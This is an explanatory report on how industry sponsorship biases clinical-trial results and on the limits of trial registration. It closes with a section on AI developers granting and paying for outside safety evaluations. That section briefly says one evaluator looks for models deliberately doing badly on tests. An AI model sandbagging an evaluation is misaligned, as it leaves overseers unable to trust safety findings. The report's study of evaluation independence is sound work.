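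Singstock and colleagues found spin in eight of the 12 myeloma trials with only non-profit funding (67%), compared with 14 of the 54 with industry or mixed funding (26%). But the non-profit trials were also less likely to have a significant primary outcome (five of 12, compared with 30 of the 37 trials funded by industry alone). After adjustment for this and other features, funding no longer predicted spin. Trials with a significant primary outcome had much lower odds of spin (odds ratio 0.15, interval 0.03 to 0.70).

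Hughes and colleagues used software to rate the tone of the conclusions in 1,532 trials from three leading journals. The tone was strongly positive in 35% of industry-funded trials and 25% of the others. But industry-funded trials also had positive primary outcomes more often (82% compared with 54%), so the difference in tone may only reflect the difference in results.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Als-Nielsen and Yank, but the studies counted different things. A count of articles with any spin gives a mild word such as "encouraging" the same weight as an unsupported recommendation to prescribe the drug. Als-Nielsen and colleagues counted only recommendations. Funding could therefore affect what authors recommend without changing how often they use some form of spin.

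Counting spin across all trials can also hide a difference between company-funded trials and others, because authors have little need for spin when a trial succeeds, and company-funded trials succeed more often. Comparing only the failed trials would be fairer, but in the myeloma sample just 22 trials clearly missed their primary outcome, which is too few to tell whether authors with company funding respond to failure differently.

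## Bias, or sponsors backing likely winners

Company-funded trials might succeed more often because companies test better drugs. In that case, the funding effect could exist without any sponsorship bias. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies study many candidate drugs and drop most of them before large trials begin.
2. By that stage, they know a great deal about the drugs that are left.
3. Large trials are so expensive that companies pay for one only when they expect it to succeed.
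4. Public and charitable funders more often pay for trials with uncertain outcomes.

If all four are true, company trials will succeed more often than others even when everyone runs and reports them honestly.

Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, support the first three premises partly from Fries's experience, as he had often helped companies plan trials. They write that a company will not commit to a trial that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars unless it can predict a positive outcome "with considerable certainty". Schimetta, Poelz and colleagues (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, likewise comment that companies' research departments generally can't risk their hypotheses being wrong.

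Companies could produce the gap Cochrane found by being only somewhat better than other funders at picking drugs that work. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. If 61% of the drugs in other funders' trials work, about 50% of those trials will be favourable. If 79% of the drugs in company trials work, about 64% of those trials will be favourable. The ratio of these two rates is 1.28, close to Cochrane's 1.27.

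### Trials with predictable results

If researchers start trials only in equipoise, meaning they are uncertain which treatment is better, new treatments should lose about as often as they win. A funder whose new treatments win most of the time was probably not very uncertain.

Djulbegovic and colleagues (2000), in *The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research*, counted the winners in 136 published trials of treatments for myeloma. New treatments won about half of the trials with government or non-profit funding, but 74% of those with for-profit funding. The company trials also scored slightly higher for quality, though chance could explain this (p = 0.06). Djulbegovic and colleagues suggested that the bias others had reported in company research might result from starting trials without equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better.

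This explanation doesn't rule out distortion. A result can be predictable because the new drug is good or because the comparator is poor, and Djulbegovic and colleagues also urged sponsors to choose appropriate comparators.

Fries and Krishnan's term "design bias" has the same ambiguity. They used it to explain why all 45 rheumatology trials favored the sponsor's drug. They meant that companies use extensive preliminary data to design trials likely to be positive. That includes picking a promising drug, which distorts nothing. But it also includes picking the patients, doses, outcomes and comparators most likely to produce a positive result, and those choices can make a drug look better than it is.

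Felson and Glantz (2004), in *A surplus of positive trials*, replied that good drugs could not explain a perfect record. Even if a drug works, a trial with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing the benefit. If all 45 trials had tested effective drugs with 80% power, the chance that every one succeeded would be 0.8⁴⁵, or about 4 in 100,000. Each trial would need a power of about 98.5% for a perfect record to be as likely as not. (The 45 results were not fully independent, because a few abstracts reported other outcomes of earlier trials.)

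Felson and Glantz suspected publication bias and abstracts that presented the most favourable of several outcomes or analyses. Fries and Krishnan had thought publication bias too small to matter much, citing cancer research in which 81% of positive trials and 70% of negative ones were published. At those rates, publication bias would raise the share of positive trials only from 80% to 82%. Companies would have had to withhold failures far more selectively to produce 45 wins out of 45.

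### The ethical cost of expecting to win

Defending companies on the grounds that they back likely winners creates an ethical problem. If a company is nearly certain that its drug is better, it also expects the patients in the other group to do worse.

Many ethicists allow doctors to randomise patients only in equipoise, so that doctors never knowingly give a patient an inferior treatment. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* distinguishes two versions of the rule. Charles Fried's version requires the individual investigator to be undecided between the treatments. Benjamin Freedman's requires only that doctors as a group be undecided, so a doctor with a preference can still enrol patients.

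Fries and Krishnan thought the rule should be dropped. A patient decides whether to join a trial before knowing which treatment she will get, so they argued that she should compare usual care with the average of the trial's groups. If doctors expect a new drug to reduce arthritis pain by 40% and the usual drug reduces it by 20%, a patient who joins can expect an average reduction of 30%. That is better than usual care, even though the trial is not in equipoise. A placebo can reverse this. If usual care reduces pain by 30%, the placebo by 10% and the new drug by 40%, the trial's average is 25%, so she would do better to stay out. Even then, Fries and Krishnan would let her join for other reasons, such as wanting to help future patients.

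Felson and Glantz objected that nobody can determine such expected values reliably, and that the sponsors and investigators who would estimate them want the treatment to succeed. They also pointed out that if companies were right almost every time, no controversy would remain to justify a randomised trial.

Ashcroft (2004), in *Ethics of randomised controlled trials*, also defended equipoise, partly because sponsors often care about different outcomes than patients and doctors do. This seems right. A company may be almost sure that its drug will beat a placebo on a symptom scale while doctors remain unsure whether it is better than the drug they already prescribe, which beating a placebo would not settle. Fries and Krishnan's argument works best for trials that regulators require, and less well for trials designed mainly to help sell a drug.

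### The same two drugs with different payers

Researchers can separate drug quality from the sponsor's influence by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different sponsors. If a company funded its trials because its drug was better than a rival, the drug should still beat that rival when someone else funds the trial.

Felson and Glantz describe a hyaluronic acid preparation, injected for knee arthritis, that had very positive results in two trials sponsored by its maker. In a third trial, where it was the comparator for another hyaluronic acid product, it had no efficacy.

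Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics with 1,215 arms (groups of patients assigned to one treatment). She counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial, had a link to an author, or was the source of the data. In a trial of two companies' drugs, one drug could therefore count as sponsored while the other did not.

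One of her examples is a set of trials comparing Wyeth's antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) with Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if funding made no difference.

To use trials more fully, Oostrom compared how far a drug beat its comparator with and without sponsorship. In trials where paroxetine was sponsored, 47% of patients responded to it and 31% to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the trial where it was not sponsored, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship. (The smaller gap comes from a single trial, so this estimate is also very uncertain.)

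She combined all the comparisons in a regression:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γ × X + G + ε

Here y is a drug's efficacy in one arm of a trial, usually measured relative to the placebo or the least effective drug. Sponsor is 1 if the drug is sponsored and 0 if it isn't. X is the year of publication and the rating scale, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The important term is G, a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, so venlafaxine has one baseline against fluoxetine and another against sertraline. Because of G, the regression compares venlafaxine's sponsored results against fluoxetine only with its unsponsored results against fluoxetine. The coefficient β is then the average advantage a drug has when it is sponsored.

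Oostrom estimated β at 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.27). The average arm had a relative efficacy of 0.35, so the advantage is about half the average difference that trials reported. These are standard deviations across trial arms, not across patients, so they aren't comparable with the effect sizes in the FDA studies. Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective one in its trial.

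### What Oostrom ruled out

The comparison partly supports the likely-winner argument. When Oostrom ignored which drugs a trial tested, sponsored arms had an advantage of 0.38, more than twice the advantage within pairs. In the online appendix, Oostrom attributes part of the larger gap to companies testing more effective drugs than academics and governments do. But another part arises because placebos are never sponsored, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from companies choosing better drugs.

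Companies also chose weaker comparators. When a drug was sponsored, the drugs or placebos it was tested against had an average efficacy about 0.13 standard deviations lower than when it was not. Oostrom's main estimate excludes any benefit from this because it holds the comparator fixed. A company that always picks weak comparators could therefore greatly influence the literature without increasing β.

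The table shows how the advantage changed in some of her other analyses.

| Analysis | Advantage when sponsored (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of drugs | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |
| Adjusted for years since the drug's approval | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Adjusted for trial and patient features | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Larger arms given more weight | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) |
| Pairs with at least one trial without industry funding | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27) |
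| Pairs tested only in industry-funded trials | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.46) |

The adjustment for years since approval addresses one version of the likely-winner argument. A drug may reach the market partly because it did unusually well by luck in its early trials, which its maker funded. Later trials by others would then give less impressive results even if nobody had distorted anything. The adjustment reduced the advantage somewhat but did not remove it.

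Differences between companies and academics also can't easily explain the last row, because industry funded every trial in it. Companies with rival drugs have opposite interests, so one would expect a larger effect there. The estimate is larger, but too imprecise to show that the difference is real.

The estimates also depend on few trials per pair of drugs. In 22 of the 25 head-to-head antidepressant comparisons in the appendix, either the sponsored or the unsponsored side has only one arm. For antipsychotics alone, the advantage was 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. Oostrom's result is therefore much more convincing as an average over many antidepressant trials than as a finding about any one drug.

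She then looked for the cause. Trial design seemed to matter little, since sponsored and unsponsored arms of the same pair were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. She estimated that the measured features of trials and patients explain only 4% of the sponsored drugs' advantage, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so they could account for almost half of it. She also had no data on some features, such as whether patients had other illnesses or how closely doctors monitored them.

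### How much publication bias explains

Oostrom also had data on 77 unpublished trials. For sponsored arms, an extra standard deviation of efficacy raised the trial's chance of publication by 15 percentage points. For unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points, which chance could explain.

This shows that publication depended on how well the sponsor's drug performed, which is hard to explain by companies' skill at choosing drugs. It doesn't settle whether companies leave failures unpublished more often than academics do, because the unsponsored arms include placebos and rivals' drugs in companies' own trials.

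It is harder to tell how much of the advantage would disappear if every trial were public. That depends on how many trials have results that are not public. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but her sample had results for only 23% of them. She therefore considered scenarios with about four times as many trials as her sample.

| Assumption about missing trials | Fall in the sponsor's advantage |
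|---|---|
| There are none beyond the 77 known unpublished trials | About 20% |
| There are four trials for each known unpublished one | About 50% |
| There are four trials for every trial in the sample, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect, but this requires an assumption at least as strong as the one in the second row. The third row is more of a thought experiment, because it counts each known unpublished trial 19 times. It also applies a ratio from registered antidepressant trials to antipsychotics and to trials from decades earlier. Some of the missing trials may have stopped early and had few results to hide. The trials she could observe suggest that publication bias explains closer to 20% of the effect, though the true share is probably higher because some completed trials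 remain hidden.

If publication bias explains most of the advantage, that supports Sterne's view that published trials can be sound while the evidence as a whole is biased.

### The advantage in preregistered trials

Preregistration should make it harder to hide a failed trial, so Oostrom tested whether the sponsor's advantage shrank after medical journals began requiring it in 2005. The advantage was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant fall of 0.155.

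She also compared trials by whether researchers had registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov. The advantage was 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones. This difference is less certain (p < 0.10), and only 12% of the arms came from registered trials.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration. On average, registered trials took place about ten years later than unregistered trials of the same drugs, and attitudes to openness and American rules on posting results changed over the same period. The advantage may have been shrinking anyway, since it falls from 0.17 to 0.10 when Oostrom excludes trials from before 1991. Registration alone also leaves many results hidden, as the 163 registered trials show.

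### An analysis that found no substantial difference

*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients in a network meta-analysis. It found that industry funding "was not associated with substantial differences" in how many patients responded or dropped out. The difference from Oostrom's result is surprising because she took her antidepressant trials from the same collection.

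The two analyses probably differ mainly in what they compared. Cipriani and colleagues describe their result as being about industry funding in general. They caution that few of their trials lacked such funding and that many disclosed no funder. Companies funded at least 78% of the trials. As with the statin trials, comparing industry-funded trials with the rest can miss the influence of rival companies. Oostrom recorded which drug's maker was involved, so her method could detect that influence.

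Cipriani and colleagues also obtained unpublished information on 274 of the trials and used it wherever it differed from the published version. Oostrom's main estimate excludes unpublished trials, so more publication bias remains in it. This difference can explain only part of the disagreement, because adding the known unpublished trials to her analysis removed only about a fifth of the advantage.

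The network meta-analysis itself shows some sign of a similar effect. In head-to-head trials, the same drug appeared more effective when it was the new treatment than when it was the older comparator, by a factor of 1.18 (95% credible interval 1.09 to 1.27, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). Cipriani and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of a new drug, or that selective reporting may be worse around its launch. The new drug is often the sponsor's, so this "novelty effect" and Oostrom's sponsorship effect may partly be the same thing.

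The 2018 result comes from a broad comparison of industry-funded trials with a small and poorly documented group of other trials. It found no large difference between them, but this is not evidence that funding has no effect. Oostrom's comparison is better suited to the question but uses fewer trials.

### Which findings survive

The likely-winner argument applies to some of the evidence on sponsorship much better than to the rest.

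| Finding | Could better drugs explain it? |
|---|---|
| Sponsored trials have favourable results more often | Yes, because the trials test different drugs |
| The winner of a head-to-head trial tends to change with the sponsor | No, if the trials compare the same drugs |
| Journals show larger antidepressant effects than the FDA's files | No, because both cover the same set of trials |
| The reanalysis of Study 329 counted more harms | No, because it used the same patients |
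| Authors with company funding recommend drugs more often after adjustment for results | No, unless the adjustment missed real differences in results |

The pooled ratios are therefore the weakest evidence of bias, although they are quoted most often. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 for favourable results could arise entirely from companies choosing to test drugs that were likely to succeed. Oostrom's results make this unlikely for psychiatric drugs, but they are not enough to work out how much of the ratio for medicine as a whole comes from selection and how much from bias.

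Head-to-head trials are harder to classify. The quality of the drugs can't explain why three antipsychotics seemed to beat one another in a circle. But "backing likely winners" can also mean running only comparisons that suit the sponsor's drug, including the choice of doses and patients. That would explain the circular results, but those design choices are what critics object to.

The same is true of research agendas, because a company that avoids a trial it expects to lose is doing what the third premise describes.

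The studies of ghost authorship and publication rights neither support nor weaken the likely-winner argument, because most of them recorded who controlled a trial rather than how it turned out. The argument can also apply to harms. Companies drop toxic drugs early, so a manufacturer's later trials could show few side effects without being biased. But this can't explain why authors with manufacturer funding were more willing to call asthma drugs safe after finding a significant increase in adverse effects.

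In *How pharmaceutical industry funding affects trial outcomes*, Sismondo (2008) argued that the association between funding and results has several demonstrated causes, including trial design and publication bias, and that all of them arise from close contact between companies and researchers, through ghost-management and social ties. He therefore considered most proposed remedies too piecemeal, and would probably think it a mistake to look for one main explanation.

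*Evaluating solutions to sponsorship bias* (2008) counts "multiple trials with predictable outcomes" as a way sponsorship biases research, whereas Fries and Krishnan considered predictable trials efficient. It concludes that disclosure, reporting standards and trial registries can't eliminate the bias, and that only completely separating public clinical research from industry funding can.

Oostrom's results give some reason to be less pessimistic about registries. If preregistration caused even half of the fall in the sponsor's advantage after 2005, a fairly inexpensive rule removed about a third of the earlier advantage. But she held the drugs and the outcome fixed, so her estimate leaves out weak comparators, neglected questions and oversold conclusions, and Sismondo could still be right about those.

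## What changed when trials had to state their primary outcome in advance

The sponsor's advantage that Oostrom measured shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration. If the maker of the back-pain tablet registers pain at twelve weeks as the primary outcome and then publishes an article about sleep, readers can see the switch in the public registry. If the company never publishes, they can at least see that it planned the trial.

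### The journals' rule and the American law

The journals' rule came from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In their September 2004 statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, the editors said they would consider a trial for publication only if it had been registered by the time its first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had to be registered by 13 September 2005. The editors exempted phase 1 trials, which mainly test a drug's toxicity and how the body processes it.

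*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 items that a registry entry had to contain, including the funding source, the treatments, which patients could take part, the target number of patients, and the primary outcome with the time of measurement. The list did not include the statistical analysis, so a company could still choose among analyses after seeing the data. De Angelis and colleagues also complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

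The American law of 2007 goes further by also requiring sponsors to post results. According to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a US government page, its requirements took effect on 27 September 2007, but researchers did not have to comply with the detailed regulation until April 2017. According to *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, a trial's sponsor has to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The sponsor can delay the results for up to two more years if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the company is seeking approval for a new use. The law covers most controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices that have a link to the United States, apart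 from phase 1 trials.

A journal can only refuse to publish a trial, which doesn't deter a company that would rather keep it unpublished. The law also covers such trials, but it works only if the FDA enforces it. According to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, researchers can register a study at any time, even after completing it, so a registration number alone doesn't prove that they chose the outcome in advance.

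### Large heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US public agency. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and tested whether a drug or dietary supplement could prevent or treat cardiovascular disease in adults. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 later trials had been.

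| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Kaplan and Irvin think the earlier researchers had more freedom to measure many outcomes and report the most successful one. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not identify a primary outcome, while all the later ones did. Kaplan and Irvin also looked at what the later trials could have reported if they had not had to state a primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If these 12 included neither of the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have claimed a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

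These extra successes may be real effects rather than false positives. A trial of a useless drug would need to measure about 33 independent outcomes to have a 57% chance of finding a significant benefit on at least one. But a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, and a researcher who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can present the cholesterol result as the main finding.

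A public agency was the main funder of all these trials, so the fall cannot show the effect of industry funding. At most, it shows what happens when researchers in general can no longer freely choose their outcomes. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, yet only two of the 25 showed a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin report that industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to success, but this was difficult to test with their data because only two later trials lacked co-sponsorship and many earlier articles did not disclose it.

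### Other explanations for the fall

No trial before 2000 was registered and every later one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that time. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

The researchers could rule out some other explanations for the fall in the success rate. About the same share of trials used a placebo before and after 2000 (60% and 64%), so tougher comparators don't explain it. Missing trials don't explain it either. The researchers found no publication for ten trials, but even if all ten were failures from before 2000, the earlier success rate would still have been 17 of 40 (43%).

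Better standard care is harder to rule out. If patients already take drugs that lower their blood pressure and cholesterol, a new treatment has fewer heart attacks left to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin point out that trials against active treatments had much the same results as trials against placebo. This does little to rule out better care, because patients in a placebo group usually receive ordinary care too.

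The later trials might also have been bigger. Kaplan and Irvin argue that more precise trials should detect real benefits more often, which would raise the success rate. But chance also exaggerates effects less in big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and that their results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. Success rates can also fall long after registration becomes standard. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. However, there were only five trials in the first period and 12 in the last.

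Any shift towards outcomes that are harder to change explains little of the fall in the share of heart trials that showed a benefit. Many of the earlier trials measured blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the risk of death. But the share also fell among trials whose primary outcome included events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, seven of the 14 earlier trials with such outcomes showed a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

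The later treatments may also have been less promising than the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because the FDA had already approved them all, but approval for one use is weak evidence that a treatment will work for another. Ten of the later trials tested oestrogen, vitamins, omega-3 fatty acids, magnesium or an antibiotic against heart disease, and none showed a benefit. Excluding those ten raises the later success rate only to two of 15 (13%).

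Deaths from any cause offer another test, because researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the 30 earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. This fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so it is only weak evidence.

The sample is also small for the main result. Later trials were 0.14 times as likely to show a benefit as earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.55. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall, but its size is very uncertain.

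The role of registration is also less clear than the table suggests. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received funding by 1996, before Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so they can't have registered at the outset. The NHLBI was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Closer supervision could have limited the choice of outcomes even without a registry.

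Part of the fall is probably because researchers could no longer choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, since many later trials had a favourable secondary result that researchers could otherwise have reported as primary. But the study can't show how much of the fall this explains.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same period

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids the problem of other changes over time. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,122 randomised trials from all areas of medicine, published in December 2012. Positive results were slightly less common in registered trials (52%) than in unregistered ones (61%). After adjustment for sample size, funding and methods, the risk ratio for a positive result was 0.87 (0.78 to 0.98).

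Three smaller comparisons covered specialty society journals (*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*), abstracts from anaesthesiology meetings (*Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*) and acupuncture research (*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*). The table lists their results alongside Odutayo's, which are broken down by funding.

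| Trials | Positive if registered | Positive if unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| All medicine, no industry funding | 46% | 62% |
| All medicine, industry funding | 54% | 54% |
| Specialty society journals | 64% | 89% |
| Anaesthesiology abstracts* | 67% | 73% |
| Acupuncture | 53% | 56% |

*Registered in advance, compared with all others.

The gap is much smaller in all of these than in the heart trials, and for anaesthesiology and acupuncture it could be due to chance. Even the clearer gaps may not be caused by registration, since more careful researchers may be more likely to register. Odutayo and colleagues found nearly the same ratio for trials registered late (0.88) as for trials registered on time (0.87). If early commitment made the difference, one would expect late registration to have less effect, although some researchers who registered late may not yet have seen their results.

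Registration was associated with fewer positive results only in trials without industry funding (adjusted risk ratio 0.75, interval 0.63 to 0.89). For industry-funded trials, the ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.36). This is weak evidence that registration restrained academics more than companies, because only 65 industry-funded trials were unregistered, and the difference between the two ratios was barely significant (p = 0.046) and did not hold up in further checks.

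This sample also showed no overall funding effect, with positive results in 54% of trials both with and without industry funding. Among registered trials alone, industry-funded trials were positive 1.16 times as often as those without industry funding. The interval, about 0.97 to 1.38, is compatible with both no funding effect and Cochrane's 1.27.

The association may be weak partly because Odutayo and colleagues took the primary outcome from the published article. If researchers registered one outcome but published a different, successful one as primary, their trial still counted as positive.

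### Outcomes that change despite registration

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) measured how often published outcomes differ from the registered ones. The team read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial or, if that wasn't public, with the registry entry. When they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

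Of the 97 primary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance, the articles correctly reported 74 (76%). Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The articles also omitted 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that were not identified as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

The 87% figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes trials that only omitted a minor secondary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not compare trials by funding or test whether the changes favoured the treatment. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their primary outcomes. Where researchers had checked the effect of these discrepancies, about half favoured statistically significant results.

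The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that registry entries are often out of date. Researchers do sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, but Goldacre and colleagues had counted a changed outcome as correctly reported whenever the article declared the change, which takes one sentence.

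The *New England Journal of Medicine* answered that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. That comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Few doctors will spend that long on an article, so registration does little against switched outcomes unless editors or reviewers make the comparison before publication.

### Deciding to publish before the results exist

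Some psychology journals have gone further than registration by offering registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. The authors then have less to gain from a positive result, and the journal can't reject the article for having a negative one.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

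This gap is far larger than the one between registered and unregistered medical trials, perhaps because the format commits the journal as well as the authors. But nobody assigned the articles to a format at random. Psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they consider doubtful, which would produce fewer positive results even if the ordinary literature were unbiased. The samples also come from psychology, where researchers rarely have a product to sell, so the comparison shows how much selection can occur without a sponsor.

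### Enforcement in 2026

Registration has become routine for large trials, but many sponsors still don't post their results. In April 2026, the FDA announced that it had reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their legal duty to do so. King & Spalding report that the reminders concerned more than 3,000 trials, or 29.6% of those the agency had analysed.

The FDA commissioner, Martin Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The count doesn't establish this, because it includes academic researchers and the agency doesn't know what most of the missing trials found. In the sample of trials approved in 2016, companies posted results far more often than academics did.

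The penalty can reach $10,000 a day, but the FDA had never collected one, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. By April it had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years (Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*) and only eight formal notices of noncompliance. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

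A formal notice can get a company to submit missing trial results. In 2022 the FDA sent one to Ocugen over a failed trial of a drug for dry eyes, and the company submitted its results within the 30 days allowed. Late posting also seems common for drugs that succeed. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit, although some sponsors may have had permission to delay.

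### What registration leaves to the sponsor

Even if sponsors complied perfectly, registration would leave most of their choices unrestricted. A company that avoids comparing its drug with a rival's has no trial to register. If it runs the comparison, it can register a poor dose of the rival drug, a wide non-inferiority margin or a symptom scale that favours its own drug, and then follow its plan exactly. The three companies whose trials found drug A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A could have registered those trials in advance and obtained the same results.

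Registration makes some of these choices public early, so a doctor or a rival company could object to the dose before the trial ends. Under the current guideline for protocols, researchers should also explain their choice of comparator. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues state that the guideline is not meant to prescribe trial design. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, similarly doubted whether registration alone could reduce biased design, and noted that most registered cancer trials remained unpublished.

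Registering a primary outcome doesn't restrict the wording of the conclusion either. The article on the back-pain trial could accurately report pain as the registered primary outcome and still recommend the tablet as "an important first-line option". A reader who checked the registry would learn that sleep was a secondary outcome, but not that the recommendation was unjustified. Als-Nielsen found that company-funded trials recommend drugs more often when the results are similar, and nobody registers the judgement behind a recommendation.

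If companies get favourable results mainly through how they design their trials, registration should change their success rate very little. Odutayo's figures for industry-funded trials fit this, but they include so few unregistered trials that they would also fit a moderate effect of registration.

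## How AI developers grant and pay for outside evaluations

Anyone can test a publicly released AI model, but many safety questions concern things that only the developer has, such as unreleased models, versions without safety filters, and records of how a model behaved during training. An outside organisation can examine these only if the developer grants access, and the developer sets the terms. Granting access therefore makes the developer a sponsor, even if it pays nothing.

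In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests a developer's model or safety practices. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators work inside the company, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with evaluators, so its terms are easier to examine than most developers' terms.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), both have had access to records of its models' reasoning since GPT-5. SecureBio tests whether models have dangerous biological capabilities and whether their safeguards work. Transluce examines how models behave, for instance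 on questions of mental health, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also run tests. CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to hacking and to chemical and biological weapons, while the UK institute has tested their hacking abilities and tried to break their safeguards. Even government testers depend on the company's permission, since OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

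### Money and access

OpenAI offers to compensate all of its third-party assessors, though some decline, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It may pay them directly, cover the cost of using its models, or do both, and payment never depends on the results.

The ban on payment by results prevents a company from paying for a favourable finding, but an evaluator can still worry about losing the next contract. When R. A. Winkle began testing heart drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts, which such a ban would not have prevented.

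SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other work, and discloses in each public report whether the company covered its costs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic's. The two companies announced their partnership, which includes a jointly run business group, in December 2025. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

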